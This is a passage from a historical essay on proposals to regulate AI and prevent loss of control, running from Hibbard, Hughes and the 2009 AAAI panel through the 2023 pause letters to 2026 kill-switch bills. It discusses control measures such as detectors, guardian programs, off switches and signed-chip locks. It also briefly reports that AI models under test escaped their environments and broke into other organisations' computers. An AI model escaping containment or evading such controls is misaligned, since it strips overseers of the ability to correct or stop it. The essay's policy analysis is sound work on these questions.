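Another list member suggested that Hibbard send in questions. He had one for Yudkowsky about enforcement, and in *two questions for Ray Kurzweil* (Hibbard, 2006) he asked whether an AI that valued human happiness would have any motive to get around protective measures. He also asked about Kurzweil's hope that AI would share human values because it would be part of people's bodies and brains. Hibbard wrote that human values have caused much misery, and that people who became far more intelligent while keeping their competitive instincts might create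 a society that most others would hate. His concern applies to everyone who proposed merging with machines as the safe alternative to regulating them.

### Hughes's licences and detectors

Hughes gave his talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), at the next summit, in San Francisco on 8 September 2007. He told the audience that he might sound "a little bit like Darth Vader". He thought machine minds beyond the human level were very likely within fifty years and probably very dangerous. He supported work on Friendly AI but doubted that it would be enough, because a mind's motives can drift and a machine could edit its own. He also thought many enthusiasts were inconsistent, because they admitted that the singularity might be a catastrophe but still wanted to go at full speed. He pointed out that people who worry about nuclear war work on arms control and diplomacy.

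Hughes wanted governments and computer-security firms to build on the networks that already tracked viruses, adding detectors for "self-willed" machine intelligence and countermeasures against it. He cited that week's news about the Storm Worm, a program that had taken over as many as two million computers. When researchers tried to examine it, the infected machines flooded them with traffic. Hughes argued that software could be a serious nuisance even at the level of a cockroach, and said he could find hardly anyone in computer security who was thinking about what might come next.

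He acknowledged that the police in his plan would probably need AI to catch AI, and he compared them to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield. If people could safely control only fairly weak machines, the police's AI might not be powerful enough to catch the AI they were looking for.

Under his licensing scheme, a mind, human or machine, that wanted abilities as dangerous as a car would need a licence. Only accountable governments could have abilities comparable to a bomb, and Hughes suggested that perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level. He added, very cautiously, that some technology might need to be banned, saying that there might be situations in which it is not "better to be dead than to delay the Singularity".

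Licensing would be harder than the comparison with driving suggests. An examiner can watch a learner drive, and someone who drives well one day will probably drive well the next. Hughes had just argued that a machine's motives can change, so a licence based on a test would need constant renewal, and he did not say what the test would be. His plan is still closer than Joy's to a modern regulatory scheme because it matches the restriction to the danger.

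He also noted that governments already controlled some dangerous software. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, some forty countries restricted exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, including supercomputers and cryptographic software. This was a better precedent than Asilomar in one respect, since it dealt with computers and was backed by national export laws. But it was designed to keep technology from hostile countries and did not limit what a member country built at home.

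### The AAAI panel

The American AI society took up the question the following year. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's page on the panel lists 25 members, including the chairs, Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Peter Stone and Sebastian Thrun. The panel did not include Yudkowsky or anyone who had publicly called for regulating superintelligence.

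AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines, and to consider whether guidelines for research, or policies limiting what autonomous systems do, would be worthwhile. After months of discussion by email and telephone, the members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the results that August. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems", but agreed that more research into understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly, so that they could estimate how likely the different versions were.

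The panel gave more practical attention to near-term problems. One group discussed privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, smooth handovers between automatic and human control, and criminals or hostile governments using AI. It recommended working on defences before such crimes occurred. Another group considered who should pay when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen damage, much as Perri 6 had in 2001. It also considered how people would react to machines that simulate feelings.

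The report recommends no limits on research. The chairs said they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", though they welcomed the association with the biologists of 1975. They said the comparison was limited because the biologists had suddenly gained a new power and had just halted some of their experiments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

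That was a fair description of AI in 2009 and a reasonable argument against a moratorium that year. It has little bearing on the long term, which was the panel's subject. The summary also gives no argument that loss of control was unlikely. It reports the scientists' "overall comfort" and suggests telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", even though some of the same scientists were asking for research into how likely those outcomes were. It would have made more sense to do the research first. Posner's complaint about Brookhaven applies here too, because AI researchers were assessing the dangers of AI research. The panel still did far more than the British AI society, which in 2000 had refused to discuss the long term at all.

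The chairs called their report interim, and AAAI's page lists no final one. Horvitz and Selman republished it as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), in a book on the singularity. A commentary printed with it argued that better tools for collaboration were the most important way to ensure a good outcome, and that no one needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity as people do about climate change. Horvitz traced a much longer-running study back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

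### What the newspaper reported

Most people who heard of the panel learned of it from a July 2009 New York Times story headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". In the Deccan Herald's reprint, the story opens with computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by recent advances, debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control. Anyone who read only that sentence would have expected a second Asilomar, followed by a moratorium.

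The rest of the story, which is closer to the chairs' report, says that the researchers generally discounted highly centralised superintelligence and worried about criminals, lost jobs and robots that can kill on their own. Mitchell said that he had arrived thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to speak out, above all about the amount of personal data that companies collect.

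The panel did debate limits. AAAI had asked it to consider guidelines for research, and the story mentions that some work might take place in a high-security laboratory, an idea missing from the chairs' summary. The story came out before the summary, so the reporter could describe what the scientists had discussed but not what the chairs would choose to publish. The story's fault is mainly its emphasis, since it opens with a question the panel raised but does not give the answer.

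### McGinnis's case for paying for safe AI

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, cited the story as an example of the fears that might lead governments to regulate AI. In *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), he argued that those fears were overblown and that the United States should fund safe AI instead of restricting AI.

McGinnis first argued that relinquishment would fail. If the United States gave up AI alone, rogue countries would have more reason to develop it, because they would gain a larger advantage. A treaty would require verification, which had proved hard enough with Iran and North Korea. He wrote that a nuclear bomb takes a large industrial plant and can be made in relatively few ways, whereas there are many routes to AI and someone can do the research "in a garage". He thought Joy's oath for scientists was also hopeless. Many would refuse to swear it, governments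 would not let military researchers keep it, and companies would pay people to break it. Even an honest scientist could not tell which discovery would eventually lead to a dangerous machine.

The last point is the best of these and applies to any rule that tries to forbid particular ideas. The argument about garages is weaker now, because developers train the leading models of 2026 in enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find. McGinnis described the university research of 2010 accurately, but he assumed that AI research would stay cheap. His argument about rivals does not depend on garages and remains a serious difficulty for regulation.

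He began his positive case by arguing that evolution made animals put themselves first, and that AI need not want power because nobody has to build it by evolution. He allowed that a will to power might still emerge, or that a machine might be indifferent to people. But he thought indifference "much more easily cured" than malevolence, because programmers could make the machine weigh human values. This greatly underestimates the difficulty. Hibbard had spent years trying to write down such a value and had repeatedly found, or been told by others, that a machine could satisfy it in some horrible way.

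McGinnis granted that governments could not write clear requirements for a friendly AI project, or define the goal well enough to offer a prize for reaching it. He therefore proposed research grants modelled on those of the National Institutes of Health. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. A friendly AI with a head start might help protect people from unfriendly ones and help governments judge the dangers of other new technologies.

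He noted that this differed from the Singularity Institute's position. Both rejected relinquishment, but the institute seemed to want the government to stay out, while he wanted public money to give friendly AI the momentum to win. Grants don't require the enforceable rule that Yudkowsky had challenged others to name, because a reviewer can recognise a promising idea without being able to say in advance what every project must do.

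They also leave a large gap, because a grant influences only the people who apply for it, and a company with its own money can ignore the whole programme. McGinnis's chosen model, the NIH, had shown with gene splicing that a government that pays for research can regulate some of it without passing a general law, but he didn't propose this stronger use of the money. His plan would fund progress in AI as well as safety, so it would bring the danger closer if the safeguards lagged behind.

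### Regulation in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey

By 2013 there were enough proposals to warrant a survey, and Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy compiled one. It first circulated that year and appeared in a physics journal as *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. The survey sorts the proposals into measures for society, external constraints on machines, and internal designs that make machines safe.

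Sotala and Yampolskiy considered regulation among the most promising proposals for the medium term. Their list also included merging with machines, confining them, building machines that only answer questions, and giving them deliberate weaknesses in their motivation. For the long term they preferred machines that learn human values and machines with human-like minds. They therefore favored regulation as a stopgap until better designs arrived.

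The two routes to catastrophe they described help to explain the grade. Society might hand over more and more decisions to machines until it could no longer replace them, or machines might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. In either case, they wrote, making some machines safe is not enough, and a proposal also needs a way to ensure that most, or perhaps nearly all, are safe or unable to do much harm.

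McGinnis's grants fail that test on their own, and so does the Singularity Institute's plan of supporting one good project, unless the friendly machine becomes strong enough to restrain all the others. A law is at least meant to cover everyone within its territory, but it passes the test only if it also works abroad and inspectors can tell a safe machine from a dangerous one, which nobody could do in 2013. Sotala and Yampolskiy also thought the machine's internal design was harder to get right than McGinnis did. They warned that a machine programmed to satisfy human preferences might alter people's brains to make their desires easy to satisfy, the same error Hibbard had admitted in 2012.

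The survey carries the name of MIRI, whose main statement of its views had opposed regulation twelve years earlier.

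## AI policy from 2014 to 2022 and the place of loss of control in it

Governments took up AI in the 2010s because machine learning had begun to work. On a well-known image recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people. These figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the Obama administration's main report on the subject. Officials now had to think about driverless cars and medical software, which they had not had to do in 2000. Regulation also had a far more famous advocate than Hibbard or Sherman.

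### Musk's requests and the replies

Answering an audience question at MIT on 24 October 2014, Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. People remembered instead his remark about "summoning the demon", which the Washington Examiner's *Space entrepreneur thinks artificial intelligence is ‘summoning the demon’* (2014) put in its headline.

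Musk was much firmer on 15 July 2017, when he told a meeting of US state governors that they had to regulate AI "pronto". According to Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, he argued that society could regulate cars and food after the damage was done because car crashes and bad food never threatened civilisation, but that with AI it would be too late "by the time we are reactive". Inverse also quotes him describing the usual sequence, in which bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and a regulator is set up years later.

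Musk also explained why companies could not just be careful on their own. If one slows down, its shareholders will ask why a competitor is moving faster, so a regulator has to tell all the teams at once to pause and make sure their work is safe. This is a better argument for a law than Joy's, because it doesn't depend on anyone's conscience and gives even a well-meaning company a reason to want regulation. Its familiar weakness is that an American regulator can stop only American teams.

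His example of the danger was an AI that uses hacked accounts and fake news to start a war and so raise the value of defence investments. To do this, the AI would need only a financial goal and internet access, not malice.

Musk's proposal was milder than his language. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, complained in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* that journalists had overlooked this. Musk wanted a new agency immediately, but its initial goal would be to "gain insight into the status of AI activity", and it would make rules only once it understood the situation. That order makes sense, and it partly meets Yudkowsky's old challenge to name an enforceable rule. But Musk did not say how long the agency should spend learning, which matters a lot if he was right about the urgency.

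The experts who replied were mostly unimpressed. In Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested regulating the self-driving system on Musk's own Teslas, and said that people who give such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". That was an exaggeration, because more than 1,200 AI researchers had by July signed the 23 principles drawn up at a conference at Asilomar in January 2017, which include planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics merely asserted the point in dispute, saying, "We will always be in charge of our technology".

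*Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected more thoughtful answers. The writer Martin Ford thought Musk's fear was legitimate but at least 30 to 50 years early, and warned that restrictions would help China. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called Musk alarmist but agreed that governments should start regulating AI at once. Walsh meant "the stupid AI we have today": biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and companies' use of personal data. He expected researchers to have worked out safeguards for superintelligence by the time anyone needed them, but his only stated reason was that a healthy community was working on the problem.

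### The Stanford panel and the Etzionis

Several of the same people had already written down their views on regulation. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that grew out of the 2009 AAAI panel. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes it as a periodic assessment meant to last a century. The project's first report, published in September 2016, covered AI in eight areas of city life. Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, were on the panel that wrote it.

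The AI100 panel's consensus was that trying to regulate "AI" in general "would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one field to another. The panel preferred to leave medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration, drones to the aviation regulator, and so on. AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future* recommended that governments acquire technical expertise at every level and that they and private funders pay for more studies of AI's social effects. It also recommended that governments remove legal obstacles to outside research on AI systems, since computer-crime and copyright laws might forbid an academic or journalist to take a company's program apart. Quartz's *Not even brightest minds in artificial intelligence can tell you* took the report as advice against any central regulator. That may go slightly too far, because the panel also cited a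 proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission by one of its own members, Ryan Calo.

The point about definitions is sound. Hibbard's draft law, for example, defined learning in a way that covered spam filters. But regulating field by field, which works well for a program that reads X-rays, works badly for a machine that can do almost anything, because no existing agency would be responsible for it. The panel worried little about this because it expected advances to come "gradually—not in sudden, unexpected jumps", which amounts to assuming a soft takeoff.

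Etzioni went further in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* written with his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. They opposed any controls, even voluntary ones, meant to slow AI research as a whole. Machines have no goals or motivations of their own, they wrote, so driverless cars would have no reason to march on Washington. They also argued that too many countries and companies were already doing the research for anyone to control it, and that restrictions would lead to deaths, since AI was helping to detect cancer, prevent plane collisions and find people after disasters. In one trial a robot had sewn up an intestine more neatly than human surgeons, though surgeons stepped in during 40 per cent of the attempts.

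The argument about benefits is the best of these, and an advocate of regulation has to answer it. The argument about motivation is much the same as Whitby and Oliver's in 2000, and the Etzionis weakened it with their own example, a driverless car that might learn to speed from other cars on the road. The car would then have an aim that nobody gave it, and it would not have needed ambition to acquire it.

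The Etzionis proposed "AI Guardians", programs that watch other programs and keep them within limits. They thought people could not do this unaided because the systems were becoming too opaque and too fast. But they wanted people to remain the final authority, able to shut down the guardians as well. Someone who cannot follow what a system is doing will have trouble knowing when to shut it down. The Etzionis admitted they knew of no perfect answer to the question of who guards the guardians.

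They made one exception, supporting a pause in developing autonomous weapons until countries could agree on limits, and they thought a ban on fully autonomous weapons was worth exploring. The article also mentions a proposal much closer to Hibbard's. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act and an agency to certify that AI programs are safe. Congress did not adopt his proposal.

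### The White House report of 2016

Unlike most government documents of the period, the White House report discussed superintelligence openly, including the intelligence explosion and the possibility that machines would leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The committee concluded that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy", arguing that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some longer-term research.

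This argument is clever because, if it is right, nobody has to settle whether superintelligence is coming. It holds as long as the future danger is a larger version of the present ones. But a safety rule for driverless cars applies when the cars reach the road, whereas a superintelligent machine might be dangerous while it is still in the laboratory. A laboratory inspectorate or a treaty could take many years to set up and would do little about biased algorithms. People who thought the fears justified would therefore have had reason to start on some policies that others would consider a waste of money.

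The committee also relied on a long forecast. The covering letter calls it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. But a footnote cites a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. The committee also cited a survey in which half the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. An official who took the review and the survey seriously should have been much less confident in the committee's forecast.

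The committee's recommendations on monitoring were better. It recommended that a government subcommittee watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report to senior officials, and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one. This is close to what Musk wanted his agency to do first. One suggested milestone was transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned from one task to others. The committee's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Today's language models can do all of these. The committee also foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive and harder to monitor.

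MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes an interview in which President Obama took a similar view. He saw some prudence in looking for signs of general intelligence, and trusted that if it came over three or five decades, later generations would "see it coming and figure it out". Like the Stanford panel, he assumed a soft takeoff. The AI researcher Alan Bundy, in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), praised the committee because it "wisely ignores" the singularity, although the committee had explained why it set the matter aside.

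The report mentions that many people had compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), by contrast, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the right comparison was the evolution of the human brain. He made the point with a quiz that offered readers these two comparisons and a third, the hookah. He suspected that the officials knew the brain was the right comparison and did not want to alarm anyone, but he had no evidence for this.

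He asked for a public right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He answered the objection that openness would teach criminals to build dangerous machines by arguing that secrecy also protects respectable wrongdoers, such as Volkswagen, which hid its emissions-test cheating in software. He wanted the government to search for powerful AI systems around the world as it already searched for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

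These demands were more modest than his draft law of 2003, since a company that disclosed everything could carry on. But he had not given up on regulation. In his interview with MIRI about a year and a half earlier, he said it would be absurd for Americans to need a licence for explosives but not for building AI above the human level. He had also become more worried about how such a law would turn out. The American banking law of 1933 ran to 37 pages and that of 2010 to 848, and he expected the companies' lawyers to use AI to help make an AI law even more complicated. In 2018 he was still telling On Wisconsin, his university's alumni magazine, that developers should "be required to disclose".

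### Principles, an American law and a European proposal

Between 2016 and 2019, companies, professional bodies and governments issued many sets of ethical principles for AI. Of these, the Asilomar principles come closest to the calls of 2000 to 2006. They apply to research as well as products. Under them, developers should not cut corners on safety to win a race, and systems designed to improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled. The principles are voluntary, like the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology, but much vaguer, since nobody could easily check whether a company's planning was "commensurate" with an existential risk.

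Governments adopted milder principles. In May 2019, 42 countries endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. These principles include fairness, transparency, security and safety, but do not mention superintelligence.

The first large American statute on AI, the *National AI Initiative Act*, took effect on 1 January 2021. It governs the federal government's spending and planning. It authorised about $6.3 billion over five years, three quarters of it for the National Science Foundation, and its first stated purpose is to keep the United States in the lead in AI. It also orders the government's standards institute to develop a voluntary framework for companies to manage the risks of AI.

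The Act affects research mainly by funding it. It includes the idea that some research carries risks "as early as the basic research stage", but it only requires the National Science Foundation to report on options for making grant applicants supply a statement on ethics or risk. Such a requirement would be a weak version of the power that the NIH had used over gene splicing.

The 2021 Act does not mention loss of control. The word "control" appears in lists of technical topics that agencies may fund, and general AI appears once, in a requirement that an advisory committee report on "progress toward artificial general intelligence". The one study the Act orders from the National Academies is about jobs. The nanotechnology statute of 2003 had addressed the subject more directly, in a clause on AI that exceeds human capacity.

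The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 differed in that it would bind private companies. It sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and impose duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire or deciding who gets credit. Makers of high-risk systems would have to test them, keep records and let a person oversee them. These duties would begin when somebody sold a system or put it to use, so a laboratory that only trained and experimented with one would have none. The proposal also left out military AI, which had been Warwick's main example of the danger.

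The proposal came closest to addressing loss of control by requiring that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. This rule is useful for a machine that sorts job applications, but Warwick's and de Garis's doubts about off switches apply to more capable machines. The proposal did not mention superintelligence, and its list of uses did not suit general-purpose models. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 added rules for such models.

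### Why governments left loss of control aside

By 2022 governments had adopted much of what Perri 6 asked for in 2001, such as rules on decisions delegated to machines, but almost nothing of what Joy or Hibbard asked for. The reason officials and experts gave most often was that superintelligence was remote. The White House committee, Obama, Ford, Walsh and Bundy all said so in nearly the same terms. Their opinions were not really independent, since the White House committee had consulted the same community of researchers and cited both the AAAI panel and the Stanford study. Remoteness also justifies waiting only if the takeoff is soft, as most of these people assumed.

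The documents also support the view that concern about present harms crowded out concern about future ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O’Sullivan and Russell (2017) found that, in the comments the White House received in 2016, the most restrictive proposals were prompted by discrimination and inequality rather than runaway machines. They disliked those proposals and wanted regulators to wait for a compelling case that an invention would do serious harm, so they had no obvious reason to play down the fear of superintelligence. People harmed by biased algorithms could complain, whereas the war Musk warned about was hypothetical. This helps explain why governments acted on bias, but it is a weaker explanation for why they did nothing about loss of control, since a legislature can deal with both.

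The opponents certainly drew on science fiction for their language. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, told the White House that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs", and the Etzionis dismissed the idea of machine motivation as something from the movies. MIRI evidently found the association a burden, because its submission began by distancing its worries from Hollywood. It is harder to show that any official dropped the subject out of embarrassment. The nearest thing to evidence is Hibbard's suspicion that the White House was avoiding alarm.

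The evidence that industry lobbying kept superintelligence out of the law is indirect, and none of these documents shows that it did. According to AI100, Google, Facebook and Amazon had lobbied to keep the government from classing them as critical to the economy, because they feared that regulation would follow. That dispute was about cybersecurity, and it shows that the companies disliked regulation in general. The US Chamber of Commerce did dismiss "rogue AI" in 2016, on the mistaken ground that the fear depends on machines becoming conscious. Governments had their own reason to regulate the industry lightly, because they wanted to stay ahead of other countries. The Trump White House said its AI policies "accelerate AI innovation".

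Another explanation is that the people most worried about superintelligence were not asking for regulation either. The White House received 161 responses to its request for comments and reported a general consensus against broad regulation of AI research or practice. Bostrom's institute at Oxford suggested four research topics, one of them how to build a machine that doesn't resist interruption. The Future of Life Institute asked for research money. MIRI recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", citing the uncertainty among experts and the good that AI could do. MIRI published extracts from about fifteen of the responses, and of these only AAAI's suggests a new limit on AI. AAAI, which thought most fears of superintelligence were misplaced, asked the government to consider whether machines in some settings, such as financial trading, should have to make decisions slowly enough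 for people to supervise them.

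## Calls to halt or license AI and the laws that followed, 2023 to 2026

Officials had set superintelligence aside mainly because it seemed remote, but in the spring of 2023 it began to seem less so. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could write working programs and do well in professional exams. Within months people were again calling for bans, licences and inspectors, and this time many of them built AI for a living.

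### Four requests, 2023 to 2025

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023 and signed by researchers and executives, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared rules strict enough to make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for permanent regulation, including new agencies, certification, liability for harm, and tracking of large pools of computing power.

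By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel that was sceptical in 2009 about a large-scale loss of control.

The proposed six-month pause was much milder than Joy's relinquishment, because it was temporary and covered only the largest systems. But nobody had a test for "more powerful than GPT-4", and six months was very little time to meet a standard of proof that nobody knew how to meet. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk founded his own AI company in 2023, which somewhat supports his 2017 argument that companies will not slow down one at a time.

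On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The statement did not call for a law, agency or pause, which is probably why they were willing to sign it.

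In July 2023, several companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments. In November, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries including the United States and China agreed that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but they accepted no binding duties. President Biden had gone a little further in October by ordering developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

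Russell made a much fuller request to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. His *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* called for licences for AI providers, registration of hardware and possibly of large training runs, a federal agency with rule-making power, and an international coordinating body. Providers would have to show that a system met safety criteria before selling it, and Russell wrote that "if that's not possible, so be it". Hibbard had also put the burden of proof on providers in 2003.

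Russell acknowledged that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival. Much the same difficulty lay behind Yudkowsky's earlier challenge to name one enforceable rule. Russell instead listed things that no acceptable system would do, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. If a system did either, its provider would have to withdraw it at once. Providers would also need a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies. Russell did not claim that such rules guarantee safety, but an inspector could at least tell when a company had broken them. A system would have to misbehave before its provider had to withdraw it, so the rules suit a soft takeoff better than a hard one.

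Russell suggested changing the hardware to stop people who would ignore the law. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments might require those chips to run only programs with an authorised signature, and eventually only programs with a mathematical proof that they are safe. Hibbard's 2003 chip lock also relied on there being few chip factories. Russell's plan is more ambitious because the chip would check the program, not just the size of the cluster, but nobody could write such a proof for a system like GPT-4.

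Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the hearing, published a plan for a licensing body that September, but Congress did not enact it. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that three years later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised the most drastic request, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support for doing it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, though not the heads of the leading AI companies. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

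The proposed prohibition is close to the pause that Brad Sherman had wanted, and its condition about public support matches Hibbard's argument about consent. No government adopted it. In December 2025, Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### How Yudkowsky came to advocate a halt

Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter, although MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, did. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published a week later, Yudkowsky said he had not signed because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lower the cap as training methods improved, and track every advanced chip sold. They would also have to be willing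 to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

His own account of the change is mostly about research. In a TED talk in April 2023 he said that he had tried to get work on the problem started early so there would be less of a rush later, and added, "I consider myself to have failed." In the essay he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that the most likely result of building it under present conditions was that everyone would die. In 2001 he had expected safety to add little to the work and the brightest researchers to manage it, but by 2023 he no longer expected either.

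That explains why he gave up on supporting one good project, but not why he turned to governments, whose understanding he had always doubted. The likeliest reason is that a halt requires less understanding from them, since inspectors enforcing a cap on training only have to find and count chips, not understand friendliness. The cap therefore meets the challenge he set Hibbard in 2003, and it also addresses his complaint that laws would slow AI researchers but leave chipmakers alone. Lowering the cap over time follows from his old view that building an AI takes less cleverness as computing gets cheaper.

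He had no new answer to his other objection of 2001, that there is no worldwide "we" to carry out such a policy. In the talk he said he did not expect it to happen, but he had come to think that every alternative was worse.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares suggested a number for the cap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody, they wrote, should have more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If those chips are Nvidia H100s, eight of them have a peak speed of about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or eight times the limit in Hibbard's draft law. After twenty-two years Yudkowsky had come within a factor of ten of Hibbard's figure, but his purpose was stricter, since Hibbard would have allowed inspected projects above the limit to go on building superintelligence.

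### Washington in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raised the idea of pausing or slowing AI development. It warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, and reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, described the company as urging an industry-wide pause. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), it wanted a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow down temporarily. The difference matters because a company can support a coordinated pause and still continue at full speed until every rival joins.

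On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were for slowing development if that became necessary. The programmer and blogger Willison put the number of signatures at 1,324, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

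The signatories were asking for preparation now and a decision later, a more cautious position than most headlines suggested. They now included people who work in AI, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, whereas in 2017 Rodney Brooks had dismissed such warnings as coming from people outside the field. They needed a government because no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone, which is the reason Musk had given and the one Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents one bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have a federal testing centre track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves.

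That summer, AI models under test at several companies got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Russell's 2023 proposal would have required the models' makers to withdraw them. Politicians immediately began citing the incidents. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called them "science fiction come to life" and endorsed independent monitors inside AI companies. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments".

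Legislation was already under way before most of the incidents became public. Two members of the House published a long draft bill on 4 June, and on 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, came out in favour of a kill switch (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). Requiring a switch is sensible, though de Garis's doubts about off switches still apply.

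The White House preferred agreements to laws. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. According to ArcaMax, he signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models a few days before the June draft bill appeared. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by 10 September.

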